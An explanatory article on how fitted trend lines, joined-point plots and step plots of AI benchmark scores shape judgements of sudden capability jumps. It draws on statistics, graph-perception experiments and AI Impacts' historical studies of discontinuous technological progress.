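# Trend lines and joined points in AI benchmark charts: what each shows about sudden jumps in capability

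## Two ways to draw the same benchmark scores

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Many consist of a few hundred exam questions or programming problems, and the score is the percentage that a model gets right. Because each new model is tested on the same tasks, people often chart scores over time to show how fast AI is improving. Each point is normally placed at the model's release date, regardless of when the test took place. Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a public database of benchmark results, links every evaluation to that date.

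A chart maker also chooses what to draw through the points. A *fitted trend line* is a smooth line or curve that runs as close as possible to all the points and need not touch any of them. A *joined-point plot* connects each score to the next with a straight segment. For the same data, a trend line tends to suggest gradual progress, while joined points tend to suggest a series of jumps. Some charts use both. An educational chart by Globaïa shows the length of task that AI agents can finish successfully half the time, with one line connecting the record-setting models and a dashed trend line showing that length doubling every 129 days.

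The choice matters most to forecasters. They can easily extend a fitted line past the last point, as Epoch AI does with its own capability index to get what it calls a "naive forecast". Extending the last segment of a joined-point plot would be unreliable because noise in either of the two scores it connects can change its slope.

Two other kinds of chart are closely related to these. A *record series* keeps only the models that scored higher than every earlier model when they came out. A *step plot* holds the best score so far flat until a new model beats it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses both under other names. Its default data set is a record series. Its "daily max" version is a step plot, carrying the best score forward day by day, and its "daily interpolated" version draws a straight line from each record to the next. It interpolates because a period with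 many releases can look like a period of fast progress if every release counts once.

The segments in a joined-point plot are not data. Claus Wilke's textbook chapter *Visualizing time series and other functions of an independent variable* calls them "made-up data" in a sense, since measurements at the times in between would probably have missed the line, and it suggests a caption telling readers that the lines are only a guide to the eye. Whether a joined line makes sense depends on the quantity. In an example from Observable, a company that makes charting software, a temperature that goes from 60 to 65 degrees in an hour must pass through 62. A company's monthly sales totals don't have to pass through the values in between. The best available benchmark score is more like the sales totals. If a new release lifts it from 60 to 65, there may never have been a public model that scored 62. For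 data that stand for a whole interval, an earth-sciences guide from Utrecht University recommends horizontal lines, in what it calls a stairs graph. This is the same as a step plot, and it correctly shows what the public could use on a given day.

Quality control has a stricter version of the joined-point plot, the *run chart*. It shows measurements in time order around a horizontal line at their median, and it comes with rules for telling a real change from ordinary variation. Under the rules in Perla, Provost and Murray's *The run chart* (2011), six or more consecutive points on one side of the median count as a shift, and five or more consecutive rises (or falls) count as a trend. In one of the paper's examples, three hospital units have the same 24 processing times in different orders. In each unit, the average falls from 70 minutes before a change in procedure to 30 minutes after it,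 and a standard significance test gives the same highly significant result. Plotting the times in order shows differences that the averages and the test hide. The first unit improved when the procedure changed and stayed improved, the second was already improving before the change, and the third improved but then slipped back.

A series of record AI scores rises at every point by definition, so any six records in a row satisfy the trend rule, regardless of how much the models improved. The rules become useful again if one first subtracts a fitted line and applies them to the remainder.

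### Fitting a line

The usual way to fit a line is *least squares*. Write the line as y = a + bt, where t is the date, a is the starting level and b is the slope. For each measured score yᵢ at date tᵢ there is a *residual*, the measured score minus the value that the line gives for that date. Least squares picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible:

minimise Σ (yᵢ − a − btᵢ)²

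Squaring stops misses above and below the line from cancelling, and it makes large misses expensive: one miss of 10 points costs as much as a hundred misses of 1 point. The solution, with t̄ and ȳ for the average date and average score, is

b = Σ (tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²,  a = ȳ − bt̄

The line therefore passes through the average date and average score, and a score far from the average date affects the slope more than one near it. If a series is the sum of two simpler series on the same dates, its slope b is also the sum of their slopes, which makes the effect of a jump easy to calculate.

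### Jumps, bends and outliers

A straight line is defined by two numbers, its level and its slope, but scores can depart from it in at least three ways. A *jump* is a one-off rise in level, after which progress may continue at the old rate. A *bend* is a lasting change in the rate, with or without a jump. An *outlier* is a single score far from the rest that later scores do not confirm. The quality-control chapter *Looking for Signals on SPC charts* calls an outlier a "freak", which appears suddenly and then disappears, often because of a data error, and describes a shift as sudden and sustained.

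Statisticians in public health separate jumps from bends with a formula that Turner, Karahalios and colleagues (2021) use in *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies*. In slightly simplified notation it is

y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃(t − t*)D + error

Here t* is the *breakpoint*, the date when the analyst lets the line change, and D is 0 before that date and 1 after it. β₁ is the old slope, β₂ is the jump, and β₃ is the bend. Epoch AI has interpreted its capability index both as a bend, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024, and as a jump together with a steeper slope.

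The formula needs data on both sides of the break. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* gives the minimum for estimating a change of slope as two measurements before the break and two after, but estimates from so few noisy measurements will be poor. Even with more data, the result can depend on the method. Turner and colleagues refitted 190 published series in six ways, and pairs of methods disagreed about statistical significance in 4 to 25% of cases. One reason is that neighbouring measurements tend to resemble each other. Ordinary least squares ignores this, so its error bars are typically too narrow. Half of the 190 series had at least 41 points, whereas a record series of AI models may have a dozen.

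### What one jump does to the slope

On an invented benchmark, scores start at 0 and rise 5 points a year for four years, with an additional 10-point jump at year two. The score is 10 just before the jump, 20 just after it, and 30 at the end. The measurements are frequent and evenly spaced.

In general, let the window be T years long, and let a jump of J points come at a fraction p of the way through it. Since slopes add, the steady rise and the jump can go into the formula separately. The steady rise contributes its own 5 points a year. For the jump, divide the top and bottom of the slope formula by the number of measurements. The bottom is then the variance of the dates, which for dates spread evenly over T years is T²/12. On the top, the jump adds J to the last 1 − p of the measurements and nothing to the others. The average date of those later measurements lies pT/2 after the middle of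 the window, so the top comes to J(1 − p)pT/2. Dividing one by the other gives

extra slope = [J(1 − p)pT/2] / [T²/12] = 6p(1 − p)J/T

With J = 10, p = ½ and T = 4, the extra slope is 3.75, and the fitted line rises 8.75 points a year. (The approximation survives sparse data quite well. With only eight half-yearly scores the extra slope is 3.81.)

The fitted slope is higher than the 5 points a year at which scores rose on every day but one. It is also higher than the average gain of 7.5 points a year, which counts the full 30-point rise over four years. A jump near the middle of the period puts early scores further below the mean score and late scores further above it, which makes the fitted line steeper. The fitted slope exceeds the average yearly gain whenever the jump falls between about 21% and 79% of the way through the period.

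The line passes through the average point, a score of 15 at year two. At year five, one year past the window, it gives 15 + 3 × 8.75 = 41.25, while the true value is 35. The gap widens by 3.75 points with each additional year of forecast.

A bend in the trend causes the opposite forecasting error. Suppose the rate doubles at year two, from 5 to 10 points a year, with no jump. This series also begins at 0 and ends at 30, but the fitted line now forecasts scores that are too low. For comparison, the table also includes a steady series with one outlier, a monthly score that is 10 points too high.

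| What happens at year two | Score at year two | Score at year four | Fitted slope, points a year | Line at year five | True value at year five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-point jump | 20 | 30 | 8.75 | 41.25 | 35 |
| Rate doubles to 10 a year | 10 | 30 | 7.5 | 35 | 40 |
| One score 10 points too high | 20 | 20 | 5 | 25.2 | 25 |

At year two, the jump and the outlier look the same on the chart because each is a steady series ending in a 20. Only later scores can show which it is. Perla and colleagues warn that people often over-react or under-react to the most recent point, and a reader at year two couldn't tell from the chart which they were doing.

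Once the later scores are available, the residuals show the jump clearly. In the jump example they begin at +2.5, fall to −5 just before year two, leap to +5 and fall again to −2.5. The 48 monthly scores therefore form only four unbroken runs above or below the line. By the table in Perla and colleagues' paper, fewer than 18 runs in 48 points is too few to attribute to chance. Their limits are for scatter around a median, so this is a rough use of them, but 4 is far below 18. They also recommend freezing the centre line at its early value so that new data cannot shift it. The equivalent here is to fit a line to the first two years alone and extend it, which puts every later score exactly 10 points above the line.

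The date of the jump matters as well as its size. If the jump comes at year three and a half, the fitted slope is only 6.64. The line then gives 31.2 at year five, which is now too low, because few of the scores in the window reflect the new level. Trivez (1995), in *Level shifts, temporary changes and forecasting*, found a similar effect in a standard family of forecasting models. Leaving such shifts untreated made point forecasts considerably less accurate, and the loss of accuracy depended partly on how long before the forecast the shifts had occurred.

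### When the average line is right

All of this assumes that the jump happened only once. Suppose instead that scores rise 5 points a year and also jump 10 points every four years, at years two, six, ten and so on. The long-run rate is then 5 + 10/4 = 7.5 points a year. A line fitted to the first twelve years, which include three jumps, has a slope of 7.64. If the line is extended for another four years, its largest errors are about 6 points too high just before the jump at year fourteen and about 4 points too low just after it. A forecaster who expected no more jumps and projected 5 points a year would be exactly right until year fourteen, then 10 points too low for the rest of the four years.

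The jumps need not be regularly spaced. If they come at random but at a steady average rate, each is equally likely to fall anywhere in the window, and the average of 6p(1 − p) over all positions is exactly 1. Each jump then adds J/T to the slope on average, which matches its contribution to the long-run rate. The slope in any one window can still be far from that rate, particularly if the window contains a single jump. But there is no longer a systematic error, and removing the jumps would introduce one.

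So the same four years of scores, with a jump in the middle, can justify a forecast of either 5 or 7.5 points a year. The scores alone can't show which forecast is right, because that depends on what caused the jump and whether more such causes will follow.

### Steps made of noise

The opposite error needs no jump at all. Suppose that the true score rises smoothly at 5 points a year and each measurement has an independent random error with standard deviation s. The error in the difference between two scores has standard deviation s√2, because the variances add. A segment's slope is that difference divided by the time d between the points, so

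error in a segment's slope = s√2/d

For s = 1 point and d = one month, this is about 17 points a year, more than three times the slope the chart is supposed to show. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 38% of the monthly segments will slope downwards, and nearly one in five will rise at more than 20 points a year. A joined-point plot will therefore appear to show many breakthroughs and setbacks, even though the underlying trend is steady. A line fitted to four years of the same monthly scores has a slope error of about an eighth of a point a year.

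The error in a benchmark score can be larger than 1 point. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI ran an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. With s = 3, the slope of a monthly segment has an error of 51 points a year. A month is also a realistic gap between points. The successive reasoning models that set records on Epoch AI's capability index between September 2024 and June 2026 came out 16 to 104 days apart.

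Anthropic had reported 65% for that model, and Epoch AI attributes the difference to evaluation settings such as the wording of the prompt. A chart that used the developer's score for one model and an outside tester's score for the next could therefore show a 10-point jump, as large as the one in the invented example, between two equally good models.

Plotting only the record scores hides the setbacks but leaves some of the noise. Suppose ten models of identical ability are tested one after another, and their scores differ only by chance. The first sets a record automatically, the second beats it half the time, the third beats both a third of the time, and so on. The expected number of records is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + ⅒, or about 2.9. On average, the step plot will show about two advances after the first model, even though ability never improved.

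A well-known example of this from climate science is "The Escalator", an animated chart on the website Skeptical Science. It draws one temperature record first as a staircase of six cooling periods and then as a single rising trend over four decades. An accompanying version uses temperatures simulated by adding short-term cycles and noise to a steady warming of 0.2°C per decade, so the true trend is known. Separate lines through 1950–1963, 1967–1986 and 1987–2003 make the simulated record look like a staircase, while Skeptical Science reports that one line through the whole record has a slope of 0.21°C per decade. Anyone can draw the steps from the data, but they don't show the steady warming that the simulation started from.

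There is a further limit, which has nothing to do with noise. A joined-point plot is itself a continuous line. If one model scores 40 and the next, a month later, scores 50, the segment between them rises at 120 points a year. A sudden leap on any day of that month would produce this segment, and so would a steady climb from the first day to the last. The plot cannot tell a true discontinuity from a fast rise between two measurements. (A step plot is no better here, since it turns every gain, however small or gradual, into a vertical edge.)

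In principle, measuring more often would help distinguish a discontinuity from a fast but continuous rise. As the gap d shrinks, the segment across a discontinuity gets steeper without limit, while the slope of a continuous rise approaches its actual rate. But segments produced by noise also get steeper, in the same proportion as the segment across a discontinuity, so steepness alone is poor evidence of a jump. It is better to compare the size of the rise with s√2, the standard deviation of the noise in the difference between two scores, which does not depend on d. A 10-point rise is about seven standard deviations if s is 1 point, and fewer than two and a half if s is 3.

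In a chart of AI benchmark scores, a step that is larger than the noise and persists in later scores is a real change in level, though a fitted line may smooth it out. The step should change a forecast only if the line's slope doesn't already correctly reflect it as one of a series of steps.

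## What people read from joined points and fitted lines

Psychologists and visualization researchers have tested how a chart's format changes what people see in the same data. Most of these experiments compared joined points with bars or separate points, and none of those below used AI scores, so they are only indirect evidence about fitted lines.

### Joining the points

In *Bars and Lines*, Zacks and Tversky (1999) showed 69 Stanford undergraduates a graph of two values, A and B, and asked them to describe it in a sentence. Some students saw two bars and the others saw two dots joined by a line. For two values, "B is higher than A" and "Y rises from A to B" give the same information, but all 36 students who saw the line described a trend, while 28 of the 33 who saw bars compared two separate values.

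The choice of bars or a line still affected how students read a graph when it had a subject. Another 106 students saw graphs of average height, either for 10- and 12-year-olds or for females and males. For the two ages, 14 of the 23 students who saw a line described a trend, against 2 of the 30 who saw bars. Three of the 25 students who saw a line for females and males also described a trend, although sex isn't a scale. One wrote, "The more male a person is, the taller he/she is." By Zacks and Tversky's odds ratios, the type of graph had about twice the effect of the subject.

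AI models are separate products too, so a line between two of them may encourage readers to say that capability rose, whereas bars would lead them to say that one model beat another. Seeing a rise is different from seeing a sudden jump. If anything, a rising line suggests that capability passed through the values in between.

With longer series, joining the points draws attention to the latest change. Theocharis, Smith and Harvey (2018), in *The influence of graphical format on judgmental forecasting accuracy*, gave 60 London students 30 years of Atlantic hurricane counts and asked for forecasts of the next five years. The students repeated this for 13 overlapping periods. Half saw joined points and half saw separate points. The counts had no significant trend, and one year's count was almost no help in predicting the next, so the best forecast was always close to the average.

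Both groups put their forecasts too close to the last count, and the joined points made this worse. Averaged over the 13 periods, first-year forecasts made with joined points were about 2.5 hurricanes away from the last count and 2.4 from the long-run average. Those made with separate points were about 3.0 and 1.9 hurricanes away. When asked about their strategy, 18 of the 30 students who saw joined points mentioned following the pattern of the last segment, compared with 8 of the 30 who saw separate points. The format made little difference to how far each later forecast moved from the one before.

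A second experiment by Theocharis and colleagues is closer to the situation after a surprising AI release. Eighty students each divided an imaginary £100 between possible hurricane counts for the following year, once for a series ending in 2004, which had 9 hurricanes, and once for a series ending in 2005, which had 15. The extreme 2005 count led students to bet much more on high counts when the points were joined, but barely changed their bets when the points were separate. It should have had little effect, because it was one observation in 30 in a series without a trend.

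Benchmark scores do have a trend, and in data with a trend the difference between joined and separate points is less clear. In *Bars, lines and points* (Reimers and Harvey, 2022), participants saw 50 periods of a company's sales and forecast the next eight. For rising sales (856 people analysed), forecasts were highest from separate points, lower from joined points and lowest from bars. For falling sales (783 people), forecasts were again lowest from bars, but joined and separate points did not differ significantly. In every format people "damped" the trend, making flatter forecasts than the data justified.

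Joined points also affect how people estimate averages. Moritz, Padilla and colleagues (2023) found in *Average Estimates in Line Graphs Are Biased Toward Areas of Higher Variability* that people's estimates of a series' average are biased towards the values in the stretches where the line moves up and down most. The bias is smallest when the points are not joined. A likely reason for the bias is that a steep segment is longer than a flat one over the same period, so it takes up more of the chart.

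### Fitting a line by eye

People are fairly good at estimating trends by eye. In *Regression by Eye*, Correll and Heer (2017) asked online participants to estimate the trends in several kinds of chart and found the estimates accurate for many standard types. Reimers and Harvey describe the task as adjusting a line or curve to fit 100 values, shown as separate points, joined points or a joined line with the area below it filled in. Noise made the estimates less accurate. Filling in the area lowered them, and outliers could pull them away from the least-squares line.

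Even a quick judgement of direction follows a statistical rule. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Trend judgment as a perceptual building block of graphicacy and mathematics*, asked 3,943 adults whether scatterplots of 6 to 66 points went up or down. The share answering "up" closely followed the t-value that a statistician would use to test for a trend:

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

Here n is the number of points and r is their correlation, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when there is no linear trend. For r = 0.5, t is about 1.2 with 6 points and 4.6 with 66. The same rule predicted the answers of 27 six-year-olds who had never studied graphs and of 87 Himba people in Namibia who had little or no schooling.

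However, the line people see is often steeper than the least-squares line. In *La perception des graphiques*, a lecture series at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2025) reviews evidence that the perceived line lies closer to the principal axis of the points. The principal axis minimises squared distances at right angles to the line, whereas least squares uses vertical distances. If the points spread equally far across and up the page and have a correlation of 0.8, the least-squares line has a slope of 0.8 on the page, and the principal axis has a slope of 1.

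This bias would make forecasts of a rising series too high, while the damping that Reimers and Harvey found makes them too low. The findings may conflict because one task used abstract scatterplots and the other used sales figures, which people might expect to level off. It isn't obvious which bias would be stronger for a chart of AI scores.

Outliers can also affect the trend people see. Ciccione, Dehaene and Dehaene (2022) briefly showed people scatterplots with up to four points that didn't belong to the main trend. In Dehaene's account, each plot had 18 points, and people who hadn't been warned about the outliers gave them as much weight as the other points. A warning reduced the outliers' influence but didn't remove it, even when they were far enough from the trend for people to spot.

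Several measures of AI progress grow roughly exponentially, and people extend exponential trends less accurately than straight ones. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend both kinds. Participants extended the straight trends accurately but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy. The results fit a model in which people sometimes mistake a noisy exponential for a quadratic curve, which grows with the square of time.

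That mistake is easy to make and can lead to large errors, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. The quadratic curve that matches it at the start, at year two and at year four stays within 1 unit of it over those four years. At year six, the quadratic gives 37, but the true value is 64.

People underestimated less when they saw a clean exponential curve instead of noisy points, and also when the vertical axis was logarithmic, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. Dehaene therefore recommends drawing the best-fitting exponential over the data. The experiment didn't test a curve drawn over noisy points, and its clean curve was built to have the right shape. A forecaster who draws the wrong curve could make the error worse.

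Readers may not notice when a curve is wrong. *Beware of Validation by Eye* (Braun, Chang and colleagues, 2024) found that people are better at fitting a line to a scatterplot than at judging whether a line already on the plot is right.

No one seems to have shown one group a fitted line and another group joined points from the same series, then asked both whether progress had jumped. The common claim that fitted lines look gradual and joined points look jumpy is therefore plausible but untested. The hurricane experiments suggest that joined points would make people rely too heavily on the newest model's score. The work on exponentials suggests that a fitted curve would help people forecast fast growth, provided that someone has checked its shape by a better method than looking at it.

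### Run-chart tests

The run chart, introduced earlier, is such a method from quality control. If a process is stable and its measurements are independent, each measurement is equally likely to fall above or below the median line. An analyst ignores any measurement exactly on the median, finds the longest run on one side, and counts the crossings, where consecutive measurements fall on opposite sides of the line. A shift in the process tends to produce a long run and few crossings.

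A fixed rule, such as the six in a row that Perla and colleagues use, gives more false alarms as the chart gets longer, because a longer series of coin tosses is more likely to contain a run of six. Jacob Anhøj and Anne Vingaard Olesen used simulated series in *Run Charts Revisited* (2014) to study limits that change with the number of measurements, n. The longest run is a signal if it exceeds log₂ n + 3, rounded to the nearest whole number. The number of crossings is a signal if it is below the 5th percentile of the number of heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The table gives these limits and the chance that fair coin tosses would trigger the six-in-a-row rule.

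| Number of measurements | Chance of six or more in a row | Longest run that is a signal | Crossings that are a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18% | 8 or more | 3 or fewer |
| 24 | 29% | 9 or more | 7 or fewer |
| 48 | 53% | 10 or more | 17 or fewer |

In the simulations, these two tests detected both shifts and gradual drifts, and they gave false alarms in about 5% of stable series, regardless of length. The rule based on several consecutive rises or falls was almost useless for detecting a steady drift, because noise keeps interrupting the sequence.

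A benchmark series isn't stable, so the tests say nothing useful about its raw scores. Take 16 invented quarterly scores:

20.1, 19.5, 20.5, 22.3, 22.6, 25.0, 26.2, 27.8, 29.4, 32.6, 35.2, 36.4, 40.3, 42.5, 45.7, 49.9

The first eight scores are below the median of 28.6 and the last eight are above it. The longest run is therefore eight, and the scores cross the median only once. Both tests give a signal, but it means only that the scores went up.

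Testing the residuals around zero is more informative. The least-squares straight line for these scores rises 2 points a quarter, from 16 to 46. It seems to fit well, since it accounts for 96% of the variance in the scores. It leaves these residuals:

+4.1, +1.5, +0.5, +0.3, −1.4, −1.0, −1.8, −2.2, −2.6, −1.4, −0.8, −1.6, +0.3, +0.5, +1.7, +3.9

Eight negative residuals in a row are enough to signal a poor fit, and so are two crossings. The line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, so the scores are accelerating. The line's forecast for the next quarter is 48, which is below the 49.9 that the latest model has already scored.

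A quadratic curve fitted to the same scores leaves these residuals:

+0.6, −0.6, −0.4, +0.4, −0.5, +0.5, +0.1, −0.1, −0.5, +0.5, +0.7, −0.7, +0.4, −0.4, −0.4, +0.4

The longest run is now two and there are ten crossings, so the curve passes both tests. Extended to a year after the last score, the curve reaches 65 and the straight line reaches 54. Passing doesn't prove that the curve will match later scores, because another curve could fit these 16 scores about as well and then diverge from it.

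The order of the signs is a clue to what is wrong with a line. A run of positive signs, then negative, then positive, as here, suggests acceleration, while negative, positive, negative suggests a slowdown. Four alternating runs that start with a positive one suggest a single upward jump, as in the earlier example.

Even when the fitted line is right, many scores in a row can fall on the same side of it because they share an error, such as one caused by a change of evaluation settings partway through the series.

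Short series limit these tests more severely. With 12 scores, a signal requires at least eight consecutive scores on one side of the line or no more than two crossings. If the scores rise steadily except for one jump halfway through, the residuals from a fitted straight line form runs of two, four, four and two, with three crossings. Neither test would detect the jump, however large it was, even if the scores contained no noise.

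## Historical jumps measured in years of earlier progress

Run-chart tests can show that scores depart from a fitted line, but not how large the departure is by the standards of the field. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI might develop, measures the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covers technologies from pyramids to superconductors. The group wanted to learn how often technologies had jumped ahead of their earlier trends, as a starting point for judging how likely AI is to do the same.

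### From a jump to a number of years

The calculation divides the progress made in one step by the earlier rate of progress, which gives the years of usual progress that arrived at once. It then subtracts the time that actually passed:

jump in years = (new value − previous value) / earlier rate − years between the two values

In AI Impacts' example, a quantity that has been rising 2 units a year is at 600, and five years later it is at 800. The 200-unit increase equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and five years had passed, so the jump is 95 years. By the same formula, the 10-point jump in the invented benchmark, where scores otherwise rose 5 points a year, is two years.

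Because of the subtraction, catching up after a pause doesn't count as a jump. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once, the formula gives zero, even though a step plot would show a tall vertical edge.

The difficult part is choosing the earlier rate. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers reconsidered the past trend at every data point. They assumed it was linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else. If it didn't curve upwards, they usually treated it as linear, and in ambiguous cases they leaned towards exponential. For an exponential trend, the formula uses logarithms, so the earlier rate is a percentage a year. A single jump didn't change the trend they used for later points, but after two in a row they started a new, faster trend.

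The past rate of progress was calculated as the average rate between the first and last points of the chosen period. This is simpler than a least-squares fit, but the rate depends entirely on two measurements, so an error in either one changes the calculated size of the jump.

AI Impacts calls a jump "substantial" if it equals at least 10 years of earlier progress and "large" if it equals at least 100. Because a point can be a century ahead of a best guess when the guess was poor, a researcher also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend. The data on European book production, for instance, have one value every 50 or 100 years and contain four large jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, doesn't find it surprising that a noisy series with such wide gaps is sometimes a hundred years ahead of its curve.

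### What AI Impacts found

The group completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends, and 20 of the trends had at least one substantial jump.

| Type of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial (10 years or more) | 88 | 20 |
| Large (100 years or more) | 39 | 15 |
| Substantial and robust | 20 | 16 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events caused all 14 large robust jumps, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. The events were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

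AI Impacts picked cases that looked discontinuous, so these figures don't show how common jumps are in technology generally. The researchers collected about 90 suggestions, some by searching online for images of abrupt graphs. They describe their results as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends, though they may have missed some jumps in trends they examined only for short periods. Even in this sample, large robust jumps accounted for an average of only 14% of a trend's total progress.

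M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used distributors' catalogues of electronic components instead of famous inventions. They tracked 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. They defined the frontier as the best yearly 99th-percentile value so far, and counted an advance whenever it improved by more than about 26%. Of the episodes of advance, 77.8% lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79.3% of the gain on average, compared with 33% if the gains had been equal each year.

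The method produces some of this seemingly strong evidence for jumps. Every three-year period begins with a year selected for its large gain, which would raise the first year's share of the period's gain even if gains were random. The frontier also can't fall, so an apparent pause tends to follow a year with a few unusually good products.

### The *Great Eastern*

The British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship launched in 1858. It measured 22,990 tons by the "builder's old measurement", a formula based on a ship's length and width. *Historic trends in ship size* (AI Impacts, 2019) compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships because AI Impacts had no long data series for ships in general. The substitute is reasonable because three years before the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship in the world was only slightly bigger than the largest warship.

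The record for those warships rose from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 tons in 1855. If the growth was exponential, it averaged about 0.43% a year, and the time needed to get from 3,853 to 22,990 tons is

218 × ln(22,990 / 3,853) / ln(3,853 / 1,522) ≈ 419 years

where 218 is the number of years from 1637 to 1855. Three years had passed since 1855, so the jump is 416 years.

But the percentage growth rate of warships had been rising, and AI Impacts found that a hyperbola described their growth well. On this curve, 1 divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in a straight line. The line through the 1637 and 1855 values reaches zero in 1869, when the tonnage would be infinite. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was therefore only 11 years early, which is about the most that a ship of any size launched that year could have been.

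The table adds a straight line for comparison. All three curves pass through the same two values, and the last column extends each to 1876, when the Royal Navy launched the 8,946-ton *Inflexible*.

| Assumed growth, 1637–1855 | Size of the *Great Eastern* jump | Tonnage forecast for 1876 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | about 1,790 years | 4,080 |
| Exponential | 416 years | 4,210 |
| Hyperbolic | 11 years | infinite from 1869 |

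The hyperbola almost removes the jump, but only by forecasting ships of unlimited size within 14 years. The other two curves forecast less than half the size of the *Inflexible*. None of the three predicted the next two decades well, so there is little reason to treat any of them as the true trend from which to measure the *Great Eastern*.

The choice of curve also affects the measured jumps in warship tonnage. Using linear and exponential trends, AI Impacts found eleven jumps of between 10 and 100 years. The largest, 77 years, came in 1860 with the *Warrior*, one of the first two armoured warships with iron hulls. Using the hyperbola, no warship was more than ten years ahead of the trend. The change from wood to iron plausibly made much larger ships possible, but on the hyperbola it looks like a continuation of the trend.

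Grace describes the *Great Eastern* as a commercial failure whose cargo holds were never full. No ship exceeded its length until 1899, and Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*, which measures ships by length, puts the jump at about 40 years. The *Great Eastern* looks like a jump followed by a long plateau in a series of records, but it would look more like an outlier in a chart of all large ships, because the ships built over the next four decades were smaller.

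### No jump without a trend

A joined-point plot of ship sizes would show that the *Great Eastern* was far larger than its predecessors, whatever curve was fitted to the data. Judging how surprising the rise was requires a trend line through the earlier points. Fitting that line means deciding where the trend begins and whether it has already changed, which requires checking the individual points for jumps and bends, so both kinds of chart are needed.

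Land speed records show how much the choice of trend can matter. Measured against a single linear trend through all the records, none was more than ten years early. When AI Impacts divided the same records into several linear trends, four were 12 to 25 years early. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the rate of progress rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, and Grace considers this change of rate more fundamental than any of the jumps.

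That change of rate is a bend, and bends often accompany jumps. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change of rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. If the pattern is real, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards, and a forecast that adds the jump but then returns to the old rate would often be too low. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Sparse data could explain part of the pattern, because a bend between two measurements taken far apart in time looks like a jump at the later one.

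A jump in one quantity can also come from smooth progress in others. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, a jump equal to about 350 years of earlier progress. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none had the range to cross the ocean, so their speed didn't count towards the record. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could have made the crossing at its top speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. People could have seen some warning of the jump in a chart of aeroplane speeds and ranges, but not in the record for crossing the Atlantic.

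AI Impacts also examined two AI trends and found no substantial jump in either. The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 were so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. The other trend was in image recognition, where AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, mislabelled 16.4% of images, while every earlier entry had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three to six years of earlier progress, depending on how one expresses the error rate.

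Thresholds of 10 and 100 years suit the history of bridges better than they suit AI benchmarks. The ImageNet competition was only two years old when AlexNet entered it. If a benchmark is scored from 0 to 100 and scores rise 20 points a year, no jump can exceed five years of earlier progress, even if a new model goes from 0 to 100 overnight. The absence of ten-year jumps is therefore weak evidence that AI progress is smooth. The formula still works without the thresholds, including for a single release such as o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

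The essayist Gwern has a more basic objection, which a commenter quotes in a LessWrong discussion of *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage*. Someone can always draw a line afterwards through AlphaGo, the program that beat champions at the board game Go, and say it continued the trend of earlier programs. But progress with the earlier method had stalled, and programs using only that method still couldn't beat human champions in 2021. Gwern sees a long trend as a stack of S-shaped curves, one for each method, and thinks it continues only if somebody finds the next method.

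Gwern accuses AI Impacts of treating deep learning as unimportant because ImageNet scores follow a trend line. That is unfair to Grace, who says AlexNet made important progress, but the wider point is sound. A small jump shows that a result arrived roughly on schedule, not that it would have arrived without the new method.

### Researchers who chase records

Benchmark curves may be smooth partly because of how researchers work. Ryan Greenblatt's *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* points out that the record on ImageNet improved steadily for years, although most of the improvement seems to have come from only about ten kinds of advance. One of them was batch normalisation, a technique for stabilising the training of neural networks. Removing it from current models would greatly harm their performance, but the paper that introduced it lowered the record error rate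 only from 4.94% to 4.82%. According to Greenblatt, the researchers probably stopped improving their system once they had beaten the record. A later network, ResNet, seems to have been an exception, beating the record by a wide margin.

Suppose a new method is worth 10 points on the invented benchmark. If one laboratory develops it fully before publishing, the result is a two-year jump. If several laboratories instead publish each time they beat the record by a point, and one such result appears each month, the same 10 points take ten months. Each result then comes only about six weeks earlier than it would have at the old rate of progress from the previous record. The line joining the points steepens for those ten months instead of jumping.

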